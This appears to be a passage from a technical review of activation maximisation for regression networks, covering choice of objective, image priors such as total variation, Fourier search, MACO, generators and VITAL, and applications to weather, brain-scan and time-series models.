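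The true outcome can fall outside the band even when the prediction is inside it. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, address this problem in insurance, where they search for changes that would bring a customer's predicted risk into a lower range. For one flood policy, moving the insured contents to the upper floors lowers the predicted loss ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. But the model's 80% upper bound after the change is 0.56, above the original prediction, so the improvement may not be real.

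They therefore add a constraint from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to put an interval around each prediction. The interval contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, on average over the population. On synthetic data about driving behaviour, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the changes recommended by four search techniques met the constraint at 80% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the altered inputs come from the same population as the held-out examples, which is doubtful for inputs produced by a search.

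An analyst needs such a constraint when using the result to advise customers, who could otherwise move everything upstairs for no benefit. The constraint is unnecessary if the analyst only wants to understand the model, because the result still correctly shows that the prediction falls when the contents move upstairs.

### When the network predicts a mean and a variance

Some regression networks have two outputs for each quantity, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which together describe a normal distribution. This makes it possible to imitate the classifier objective $\log p(\text{class} \mid x)$ from Montavon and colleagues by maximising the log-density of the target value:

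$$\log p(y^* \mid x) = -\frac{(y^*-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} - \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) - \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Its gradient has one part for each output:

$$\frac{y^*-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla\mu \;+\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{(y^*-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right)\nabla\sigma^2.$$

The first part moves the mean towards the target, much as the squared-error objective does. The second part increases the variance if the mean misses the target by more than one standard deviation, making the network less certain, and decreases it if the mean misses by less. The objective is therefore a good choice for finding an input for which the network confidently predicts $y^*$, provided that the search gets close enough to the target.

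Until then, the search can improve the objective by raising the variance instead of moving the mean. Suppose the target age is 80, the predicted mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 5. Raising the standard deviation to 40 improves the objective as much as moving the mean from 40 to nearly 69. The search might do that by blurring the face or hiding half of it, with no sign of old age in the image. This is much like the suppression problem with class probabilities.

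A second problem appears near the target because a density, unlike a class probability, has no upper limit. Once the mean is at 80, each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds 2.3 to the objective, so the search can continue indefinitely by making the network more confident. Recording $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately during the search makes both problems easy to spot. Holding $\sigma$ constant in the formula removes them but turns the objective back into squared error with a different weight.

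### Raising one output while holding the others

The head-pose networks of Lathuilière and colleagues predict three angles. An analyst who maximises one of them may find that the head in the image also tilts or turns in other ways. To isolate one output, the analyst can penalise changes in the rest:

$$f_1(x) - \kappa\sum_{j\geq 2}\bigl(f_j(x)-c_j\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad \nabla f_1 - 2\kappa\sum_{j\geq 2}\bigl(f_j-c_j\bigr)\nabla f_j.$$

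Here $c_j$ is the value output $j$ should keep, usually its value for the seed input, and $\kappa$ weights the penalty. The penalty has no effect on the first step, because the other outputs have not yet moved. After that, it pulls each of them back towards its $c_j$, but never quite all the way.

Alternatively, the analyst can remove from $\nabla f_1$ the part that would change the other output. Take the linear model as $f_1$, with $\nabla f_1 = (3, 4)$, and let the second output be $f_2 = x_1 + x_2$. The part of $\nabla f_1$ along $\nabla f_2 = (1, 1)$ is $(3.5, 3.5)$, and removing it leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The search now lowers $x_1$, although raising $x_1$ alone would increase $f_1$. An analyst who saw only the resulting input could easily conclude that the model associates low values of $x_1$ with high predictions, when $x_1$ falls only to offset the rise in $x_2$ and keep $f_2$ constant.

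Progress is also slower, with the first output now rising by about 0.7 per unit of distance instead of 5. If both outputs depended on the inputs in the same proportions, the remaining gradient would be zero. That result would still be useful, because it would mean that one output cannot change without the other, at least near that input.

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe a single framework in which the analyst can match a set of target activations, ignore some of them with a mask, or maximise a weighted combination. Researchers also use this flexibility with fitted models of the brain. For example, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) synthesises images for a whole region of the visual cortex.

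### What a target sweep adds

A target sweep is a series of synthesised inputs for a sequence of target values. Its advantage over a single maximum is clearest in a model that uses different features in different parts of its range:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + 3\max(0, x_2 - 1).$$

The first feature contributes as soon as it is positive. The second has three times the effect, but only above a threshold of 1. For each target, the table gives the smallest-norm input that reaches it.

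| Target | Smallest input | From the first feature | From the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | (1.3, 3.9) | 1.3 | 8.7 |

Low predictions need only the first feature. At a target of about 1.39, crossing the threshold begins to require a smaller norm than using the first feature alone, and the solution jumps from $(1.39, 0)$ to $(0.44, 1.32)$. Above that target, the second feature contributes most of the prediction. An analyst who maximised the output under a generous limit on the norm would get an input roughly in the direction $(1, 3)$, and could not tell from it that the model ignores the second feature when predictions are low.

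The table shows the best solutions, but gradient descent may not find them. From a seed of $(0.1, 0)$, the second feature is below its threshold and has no gradient, so the search changes only the first and reaches a target of 4 at $(4, 0)$. A whole sweep from this seed would wrongly suggest that the model never uses the second feature. Starting each target's search from the previous result produces a temptingly smooth series but has the same effect. A search from $(0.1, 1.1)$ reaches the target at about $(0.46, 2.18)$, close to the smallest solution. Each target therefore needs several seeds, and the analyst should be suspicious of a sweep in which only the strength of one pattern changes.

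Choosing targets at percentiles of the training outputs ensures that each has a reasonable number of real examples near it, which the analyst can compare with the synthesised input. If the targets are evenly spaced instead, some can fall where the training data are sparse.

Ha and Bender tested target ages of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a photograph of a person whose age their network predicted to be 20. Their pixel-based method mostly changed textures. It smoothed the skin around the eyes and eyebrows for a target of 10 and darkened it for 40. For 60 and 80 it also deepened the smile lines, and the cheeks became redder as the target rose.

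The method that used a generative model's compressed code made larger changes, which are easier to name. Between ages 20 and 40, the main change was an added earring. At 60, the jaw and neck changed shape, the hair became thinner and wrinkles appeared. At 80, the lips and eyebrows were thinner and the chin was rounder. If the search had been for the highest possible age, the earring might have seemed a minor detail rather than the main change from 20 to 40.

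The same method often added glasses to make young people look older. To test whether glasses affected the network, Ha and Bender added them to other photographs with a separate image editor. The predicted age rose by seven years on average. The earring was not tested this way, and the sweep covers only one face, so its results are best treated as hypotheses.

The important features also change with the reference value in tasks other than age prediction. Letzgus and colleagues trained a small network to predict the ratings of Spanish red wines. Price was the most important feature for distinguishing an excellent wine from a bad one, but other features related to quality became much more important when they compared the excellent wine with a decent one.

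### The inverse-error objective in a weather study

Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon (2020), in *Deep multi-stations weather forecasting*, applied activation maximisation to a regression network with a different kind of objective. Their data covered 18 European cities from May 2005 to April 2020, with 18 daily weather features for each city, such as temperature, dew point, pressure, wind speed and visibility. Each input was ten days of data, or 3,240 numbers, scaled to between 0 and 1. The network predicted either the average temperature or the wind speed in six cities (Paris, Luxembourg, London, Brussels, Frankfurt and Rotterdam) two, four or six days ahead.

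They compared two network designs, each with and without self-attention, a mechanism that relates all parts of a sequence to one another. Attention usually helped. For temperatures six days ahead, the best design had a typical error of 6 to 7 degrees Fahrenheit. They then used this design, which takes all the data in as a single block, for what they call score maximisation. The score is the inverse of the mean squared error over the six cities:

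$$h = \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the weather actually measured in city $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start from a sample input, for which the correct answer is known.
2. Run the network and compute the score $h$.
3. Apply L2 normalisation to the score.
4. Compute the gradient of the normalised score with respect to the input, and add a small multiple of it to the input.
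5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then clip the input to its allowed range.

The result is a map with a value for every combination of city and weather feature. Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon interpret higher values as greater importance. They show maps for three of the ten days. They found no clear pattern, except that visibility stood out on all three days and pressure did so to a lesser extent. They write that the network predicts temperature, but the caption of the maps refers to wind speed, so it is unclear which forecast the maps concern.

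They had more success with occlusion analysis, which hides part of the input and measures how much the error grows. For temperature, it indicated that the dew point and Brussels, which lies in the middle of the target cities, were important. For wind speed, it indicated that the general weather condition was important and, less strongly, wind gusts and pressure. The study's main conclusions about which features and cities matter come from occlusion, and they don't include visibility, the clearest feature in the score maps.

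#### What maximising 1/MSE does

The gradient of the score is

$$\nabla h = -\frac{\nabla \text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}^2}.$$

The gradient of the inverse squared error points in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so taking the inverse adds no information about the network and only changes the length of the steps. For a single output that misses the true value by $d$, the gradient is proportional to $1/d^3$, so the steps are tiny when the forecast is poor and grow without limit as it approaches the true value.

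Suppose that gradient ascent is used to maximise the reciprocal of the squared error, with $f(x) = x$, a true value of 0 and a step size of 0.001. At $x = 0.1$ the forecast is nearly right, but the next step, of length 2, moves the input to $-1.9$. The gradient there is so small that the search takes about 1,600 steps to return, and it can then overshoot again. Minimising the squared error directly avoids this problem because the steps shrink near the target.

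Step 3 divides the score by its L2 norm. Because the score is a single positive number, the result is always 1, whatever the input. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the algorithm as written would never change the input. The code probably normalises the gradient instead, as is common in activation maximisation. In that case, the factor $1/\text{MSE}^2$ in the gradient cancels out, and the search takes the same steps as normalised gradient descent on the MSE.

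Clipping only at the end of the search can also move the prediction away from its target. In the linear model, a search for a prediction of 20 might arrive at $(1.2, 1.6)$. If the inputs must lie between 0 and 1, clipping changes this to $(1, 1)$, where the prediction is 17. Clipping after every step would at least let later steps adjust for the limits.

#### What the maps can mean

A more basic limitation is that the objective needs the measured weather as its target. It finds an input that would have made the forecast correct, rather than one that raises the forecast. If the measured temperature was 50 degrees, the search looks for changes that lower a forecast of 60 but raise a forecast of 40. The same feature could therefore move up on one day and down on another, even if its effect on the forecast never changed.

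The maps are also difficult to read because they show the final input, not its difference from the starting sample. The search begins with real weather, in which some features are already high on their scale from 0 to 1. Visibility would be near 1 on any clear day, so its bright band may come from the starting sample and have little to do with the network. Subtracting the starting sample from the final input would have shown how much of the band the search added.

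An objective based on the true weather is useful for investigating mistakes. Starting from a day with a bad forecast, an analyst could minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the distance from the real data, and see which small change would have corrected the forecast. To learn what makes the network forecast a warm day in Brussels, it is better to raise the Brussels output directly, perhaps while holding the other five cities constant. The band objective that Wang and colleagues proposed three years later does not need the true weather either, because the analyst chooses the desired forecasts.

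### Matching the objective to the question

| Question | Objective | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What pushes the prediction up or down? | Maximise $f(x)$ or $-f(x)$ | The search has no natural stopping point |
| What does an input with prediction $y^*$ look like? | Minimise $(f(x)-y^*)^2$ | Many different inputs qualify |
| What is enough to bring the prediction into a range? | Squared error that switches off inside the band | The result lies at the edge of the band |
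| Which input does the network confidently place at $y^*$? | Maximise $\log p(y^* \mid x)$ | The search can exploit the variance |
| What raises one output but not the others? | Maximise $f_1(x) - \kappa\sum_{j\geq 2}(f_j(x)-c_j)^2$ | Some features change only to compensate for others |
| Do the features in use change over the output range? | Minimise $(f(x)-y^*)^2$ for a series of targets | A single seed can hide the change |
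| What would have made this forecast correct? | Minimise $(f(x)-y)^2$, where $y$ is the true value | The result depends on the direction of the error |

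## Keeping the synthesised input plausible

Even with a well-chosen objective, the search can produce an image of coloured static for which the network predicts exactly the requested value. Analysts prevent this with a prior, which is anything that steers the search towards plausible inputs, such as a penalty, a restricted parameterisation of the image, or a second network that generates it. The evidence on priors comes mainly from image classifiers. With a regression model, the same priors can also shift the predicted value or add details that the model never uses.

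### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a network that predicts age is roughly linear around a grey photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, and turning any one pixel from black to white changes the predicted age by 0.1 years, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. If the search moves each of the 16,384 pixels by 1% of that range in the direction that raises the prediction, the predicted age rises by about 16 years. A person would hardly notice the difference, and the change by itself would look like static.

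The network's architecture can give the static a regular pattern. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to pooling and to strided convolutions, in which a filter moves more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, every second pixel lies under two filter positions and the pixels in between lie under one. With equal weights, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 along the row, and repeated steps add this pattern to the image. The article states that nobody fully understands the static and that tuning the step size does not remove it. In long runs, some of what the unit detects appears, but the static still dominates.

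That last observation is a problem for searches with a target value. They stop once the prediction matches the target, and noise is often the quickest way to reach it, so the search may end before anything recognisable has formed.

### Penalties on the pixels

A penalty $R(x)$ is the easiest remedy to try. Each step then follows two gradients:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \epsilon_2\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}.$$

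With the L2 penalty, the second term shrinks the whole image slightly at every step. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that this amounts to assuming that images follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The penalty limits the size of the pixel values but does little about static, because it ignores how the pixels are arranged.

Total variation does take the arrangement into account. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically, each raised to a power $\beta$:

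$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|^\beta + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|^\beta.$$

A row of 100 pixels that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 has the same L2 penalty, 1, as a row whose left half is −0.1 and right half is 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, however, the total variation is 3.96 for the alternating row and 0.04 for the row with a single edge. Spreading that edge over ten equal steps reduces its total variation to a tenth if $\beta = 2$ but leaves it unchanged if $\beta = 1$, so the higher exponent tends to blur edges.

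Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, and according to *Feature Visualization* it is equivalent to an L2 penalty that weighs each frequency differently. Both methods also suppress real edges, which is a serious side effect for an age network because wrinkles are fine lines. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but spares strong edges, is slightly better. If the network mistakes speckle for wrinkles, as Kang and colleagues suspected of theirs, a smoothing penalty will also hide the mistake.

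*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) lists extreme pixel values as another way, besides static, that a search reaches high activations. A penalty with a large exponent, $\sum|x|^\alpha$, discourages them. With $\alpha = 6$, doubling a pixel's value multiplies its contribution to the penalty by 64, compared with 4 for the L2 penalty.

Analysts combine several of these remedies. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) used total variation, an L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values) and random shifts on a network that classifies recordings of brain activity. The result hardly changed after 400 iterations.

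### Jitter, scaling and rotation

The next remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that the search maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[a(\tau(x))\bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift (jitter), change of scale or rotation. Shifting an alternating pattern by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so its effect on the activation largely averages out. A broad shape looks almost the same after the shift.

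*Feature Visualization* gives a full recipe for one large image classifier:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

This is a sensible starting point for a network that predicts age, since tilting a face does not change its age. For other regression models, a transformation can change the right answer. Suppose the search looks for an image that a head-pose network predicts has a sideways tilt of 20 degrees, and rotates the image as in the recipe. If the network is accurate, its predictions for a real head will vary with the rotation, and the average squared error cannot fall below 10, the variance of those eleven angles. The search can get a lower error only by finding an image whose predicted tilt stays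 the same as the image turns, which is probably not a picture of a head. One solution is to leave out rotation. Another is to adjust the target to match the rotation, so that after a rotation of 3 degrees the target is 23. Scaling causes the same problem for a network that estimates size.

The recipe dates from 2017 and is harder to apply to newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that on modern designs the approach fails no matter how many are added.

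### Searching in Fourier space

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up the broad shapes and high frequencies the fine detail. The search can adjust the waves instead of the pixels by writing the image as

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform, $z$ contains the numbers that the search changes, and $w$ gives low frequencies a larger weight. With plain gradient ascent, the weight enters twice, once in the gradient for $z$ and once in the conversion back to an image. A frequency with a weight of 0.1 therefore changes a hundred times more slowly than one with a weight of 1.

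*Feature Visualization* combines this with a similar transformation of the colours and runs the search for 2,560 steps. The method excludes no images and does not change which ones score highest, but the search is likely to reach different ones. The article leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother solutions.

When the search has a target value, the frequency weights affect which image it finds. Suppose a prediction depends equally on one low-frequency and one high-frequency component, and the search has to raise it by 10. In pixel space, the search raises each component by 5. With the weights above, it raises the low one by 9.9 and the high one by 0.1. Both images reach the target prediction, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the second that the network hardly uses fine detail.

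Slowing the growth of high frequencies also gives less protection in a long search. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of images that this method produced for a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They did not see this in older networks.

### Fixing the magnitude spectrum

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. People recognise objects mainly by phase. The method that Fel and colleagues propose, called MACO, therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

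$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\bigr], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

High frequencies can no longer grow, so there is no penalty weight to tune. Two transformations are enough: random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and random crops that average about 25% of the image. The search takes 256 steps.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the images help people by showing 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asking which copy would activate a given output neuron more. Participants who had seen MACO images for that neuron did better than those who had seen images from the Fourier method. Seeing the Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

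Other results for MACO vary widely. Fel and colleagues tested images made for one classifier, ResNetV2, on six others, which recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases. But when *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) applied MACO to the related ResNet-50, the network recognised only 29% of the images made for it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of these images to the class it had originally predicted, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when an auxiliary network first split its activations into sparser features. The three groups used different image sizes and objectives, so an analyst should not assume that the default settings will work on a new network.

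Fixing the spectrum also fixes the image's average brightness and the sum of its squared pixel values, which is a drawback for regression models. If a network estimates a galaxy cluster's mass largely from its total brightness, MACO cannot show this because the search cannot change the brightness. The fixed sum of squares also limits the prediction, just as a fixed norm did in the linear example. The magnitudes should at least come from the regression model's own training data, since the average spectrum of ordinary photographs is a poor match for X-ray images.

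### Searching with an image generator

A stronger prior is a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, search for the code $h$ instead of the image:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - \lambda\lVert h\rVert.$$

Backpropagation passes through the network under study and then the generator $G$, but updates only the code. Their code has 4,096 numbers, and their generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations in a late layer of a classifier. They set $\lambda$ to 0.005 and clip each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, the usual range for real photographs. The clipping improves the images considerably.

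The results looked far more natural than earlier ones, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the realism came from the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colours swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the searches for altered classes produced cut-up, miscoloured and blurred objects. A generator can therefore reproduce what a network has learned even when the learned features are unrealistic. The images were worse for networks whose design differed from that of the network used to train the generator. Human and animal faces also came out badly, which is a drawback for age prediction.

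The test does not cover two problems that arise with a continuous output. Take the model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 10$ again, with the generator $G(h) = (h, h)$ for $h$ between 0 and 3, which can only produce inputs with two equal features.

The first problem is that the generator can limit the range of predictions the search can reach. The highest prediction this generator allows is 31, so a search with a target of 40 will fail even though the model itself could output 40. A face generator trained on few people over 70 may be unable to produce a face with a predicted age of 90. The analyst can check for this in advance by reconstructing real examples with extreme outputs and comparing the network's predictions for the originals and the reconstructions. If the network predicts 88 for a photograph and 71 for its reconstruction, the reconstruction lacks something that the network uses.

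The second problem, which is harder to notice, is that the generator can add features the model doesn't use. For a target of 24, the search finds $(2, 2)$, and the equal proportions come entirely from the generator. If the model ignored $x_2$, the search would still raise it along with $x_1$. Similarly, a generator that has learned that old people have grey hair will add grey hair to an old face even if the network uses only the skin around the eyes. The earring that Ha and Bender's method added between the ages of 20 and 40 might be another such detail. The more realistic the picture, the easier it is to mistake these details for findings about the model, so a search that uses a generator needs control runs to show whether the prior produced them.

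### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (2025) largely replaces maximising activation with matching the activations of reference images. Görgün and colleagues choose about 50 of these images, for example photographs of the class in question, and record their activations in several layers of the network. They then adjust a noise image until its activations have the same distribution.

The method compares two distributions by sorting their values and pairing them by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthesised image, and 2, 9 and 4 in the reference. The largest value should become 9, the middle one 4 and the smallest 2, so the targets for the three positions are 9, 2 and 4. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 6. With several references, the method sorts the values of each and averages the sorted lists before the comparison.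 The loss discourages repeated patterns, because an image with twenty dog eyes has too many high activations in the channel that detects eyes. But it ignores where features are, and Görgün and colleagues report distorted structure in some animals and difficulty with complex scenes such as an ambulance.

VITAL was tested on five image classifiers, with three images for each of 1,000 classes. The images were then checked independently with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For ResNet50, CLIP recognised the class in 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 30% for DeepInversion, 13% for MACO and 7% for the Fourier method. It recognised 69% of real photographs. For one of the vision transformers, CLIP recognised more of VITAL's images (68%) than of the photographs (65%).

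In a study with 58 volunteers, participants rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images of inner neurons fitted real image patches that activate those neurons, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second comparison favours it, because it uses such patches as references. A further 42 participants took a test like the one Fel and colleagues had used, which measures whether people can predict the network's response:

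| Method | Correct answers, class neurons | Correct answers, inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier | 90% | 87% |

The gap is much smaller here than in CLIP's ratings. VITAL's images are far easier to recognise, but they are only slightly better at helping people predict what the network will do.

This may be because the standard loss for a class neuron compares activations in earlier layers and does not include the class score. The image therefore shows how the network represents photographs of the class, including parts that have no influence on the score. For inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance to the output. When they tried this for the mushroom class "agaric", little remained of the mushroom except the cap. They describe the choice as a trade-off between an image that people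 understand and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

To adapt VITAL to regression, an analyst could choose references whose outputs lie near the target value and add the squared error $(f(x)-y^*)^2$ to the loss. Without that term, the model might not predict the target value for the synthesised image. Relevance weights would also be important, because without them, if many of the 80-year-olds in the references wear cardigans, the synthesised one probably will too. References may be scarce for extreme targets, but this is less of a problem than it seems, since CLIP still recognised 58% of the images synthesised for ResNet50 with only five photographs per class.

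### Tuning a penalty while tracking the prediction

A more realistic image usually has a lower activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops from MACO, the class score rose from about 5 to 8.2. When they also removed the noise, it rose to 11.7. The images became less like photographs as the score rose. This trade-off matters for a regression model because the output value is part of the result.

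Even with a target value, the shift grows with the penalty weight and with the distance to the target. Minimising $(f(x)-y^*)^2 + \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ in the linear model gives the prediction

$$f(x^*) = y^* - \frac{\lambda}{25+\lambda}\,(y^*-10),$$

where 25 is the squared length of the gradient and 10 the prediction for a blank input.

| $\lambda$ | Prediction for a target of 20 | Prediction for a target of 40 |
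|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.8 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| 25 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

A strong penalty therefore compresses a target sweep towards the prediction for a blank input. With $\lambda = 25$, images labelled 20 to 40 would really cover only 15 to 25. The following procedure keeps this under control:

1. Divide the squared error by the variance of the training outputs, and each penalty by its typical value for real examples.
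2. Run the search without a penalty from several seeds. If the prediction does not reach the target, change the step size or the seed first, because a penalty will only make it harder.
3. Start with a very small weight, such as 0.001, and triple it from run to run. Each time, record the prediction for the final image without random transformations, and the size of the penalty.
4. Mark the weights for which the prediction is within tolerance of the target. The network's typical error on held-out data is a reasonable tolerance.
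5. Among these, choose the smallest weight that brings the penalty into the range found in real examples. If there is none, the prior and the target are incompatible, and it is better to report this than to relax the tolerance.
6. Repeat the check at both ends of a target sweep, and label every image with the prediction it reached instead of the target.

If the prediction falls slightly short of the desired value, the analyst can set a higher target. In the linear model with $\lambda = 5$, a target of 22 gives a prediction of exactly 20. When the analyst maximises the output instead, there is no target to compare the prediction with, so it is best to show images for several values of $\lambda$, each with its prediction.

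Judging the images by eye cannot replace this procedure. Nguyen and colleagues chose their generator's settings by image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

### Brain scans

In medical images, it is often unclear what a plausible result should look like. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, dealt with this by adding features of known shape. They added artificial lesions, either round with soft edges or square with sharp ones, to about half of 136,080 slices from the brain scans of 1,854 people. One network learned to detect the round lesions and another the square ones, both with over 99% accuracy. A third network learned to identify a person's sex from the full scan with 92% accuracy.

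They started from noise and maximised individual channels with an L1 penalty. By the third layer, the images for the square lesions were full of rectangles, and those for the round lesions showed a honeycomb of circles. The images for the sex classifier were blurred and hard to interpret. The method recovered simple local shapes but gave no clear result for the real task of classifying sex, which is closer to estimating age from a brain scan.

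They also compared the side effects of different remedies on the square-lesion network, mostly applying transformations at every 50th step:

| Remedy | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Rotation, shifting, resizing | Artefacts at the edges of the image |
| Random crops | Strong magnification and smoothing |
| Random brightness | Changed contrast |
| Total-variation smoothing | Mild smoothing, most visible where contrast is high |
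| Switching bilateral filter | Too much smoothing, possibly because of the dark background |

Eitel and colleagues use "jitter" to mean random changes in brightness, though elsewhere the word means small shifts in position. In a regression model whose output depends on scan intensity, changing the brightness would also change the quantity of interest.

Some channels produced almost uniform images. Eitel and colleagues suggest that the network may have had more parameters than it needed. The penalty is another possible cause, because they used a weight of 10 throughout, and a weight that suits one channel can be too strong for another.

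### Time series and tables

A time series has neighbours in time just as an image has neighbouring pixels, so most of the penalties carry over. Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, call their version Sequence Dreaming. It minimises

$$\frac{|S(x)-S_T|^2}{|S_T|^2} + \lambda_\alpha\lVert x\rVert_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_\beta\,TV(x) + \lambda_{sm}\,\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}|x_{i+1}-x_i|,$$

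where $S(x)$ is a class score, $S_T$ a target score and $m$ the length of the series. The last term averages the jumps between neighbouring points, so its weight does not depend on the length. The search usually starts from a real example with typical activations. It also blurs the series, clips it to the allowed range and adds noise when progress stalls. The results depend heavily on the weights, so Schlegel and colleagues choose them by grid search, trying values from 0.00001 to 0.1 for the first two and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the third.

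The first term is already a target-value objective, so the method would need few changes for regression. One would be to divide by the variance of the training outputs instead of $|S_T|^2$, which is zero when the target is zero. For a temperature forecast, dividing by $|S_T|^2$ would fail at a target of 0 °C but not at the same temperature written as 32 °F.

Schlegel and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects faults in car engines from recordings of 500 time points. They measured how unusual the results were using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average while allowing for correlations. When they searched for series that produce typical activations, the activations were 1.6 and 1.3 from the average for the two classes, well within the training data's maximum of about 5. But the synthesised series themselves were more than 50 million from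 the average, compared with at most 56 for real recordings.

Part of this enormous distance may be an artefact. Neighbouring points in a recording are so strongly correlated that even a slight departure from the usual pattern counts as many standard deviations. Schlegel and colleagues consider the measure unsuitable for raw series and suggest that the network has learned more abstract patterns. Still, the result is a reason for caution in regression, because normal hidden activations do not guarantee that an input resembles the training data.

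With several measurements per time point, as in the weather data, smoothing makes sense only along the time axis, because neighbouring columns in the table, such as pressure and wind speed, need not have similar values. In *NNVA*, the inputs are settings of a cell simulation and have no order, so neither smoothing nor shifting applies. That leaves limits on each setting and a penalty on the distance from known examples. For correlated inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a better penalty than plain L2. A height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each possible for an adult, but the combination is very rare, and only a penalty that includes the correlation will discourage it.

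## Choosing which unit or direction to visualise

An analyst can apply any of these objectives to the output neuron, a hidden unit, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. The output neuron is the obvious choice for a regression model because only its value has a unit of measurement. However, its image mixes everything that affects the prediction, which for an age network could include wrinkles, grey hair and jaw shape.

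The mixing follows from the last layer, which in most regression networks is linear:

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j h_j(x) + b, \qquad \nabla f = \sum_j w_j \nabla h_j.$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the last hidden layer and $w_j$ is its outgoing weight. Each step of a search on the output is therefore a weighted sum of the steps that would raise the individual hidden units. Visualising one hidden unit can isolate a single term of this sum. Visualising a direction is better when several units share a feature.

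### Ranking hidden units by contribution

A hidden layer can have thousands of units, so the analyst needs a way to decide which are worth visualising. In the last hidden layer, unit $j$ contributes exactly $w_j h_j$ to the prediction. Suppose an age network has three such units and a constant $b$ of 40, and predicts an age of 43 for a particular face:

| Unit | Activation | Average activation | Weight | Contribution (years) | Contribution relative to average |
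|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | +16 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −5 | −15 | −10 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 0.1 | +2 | +1.5 |

Unit 3 has the highest activation but hardly affects the prediction. Unit 1 contributes the most, but it also contributes the most for the average face. To explain why the prediction is 8.5 years below the reference value, the average of 51.5, the analyst should visualise unit 2.

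To rank units over a whole dataset, the analyst can compute each unit's share of the variance in the predictions, $\mathrm{Cov}(w_j h_j, f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The shares add up to 1, and a unit with constant activation has a share of zero. A share is negative if the unit's contribution $w_j h_j$ tends to fall when the prediction rises.

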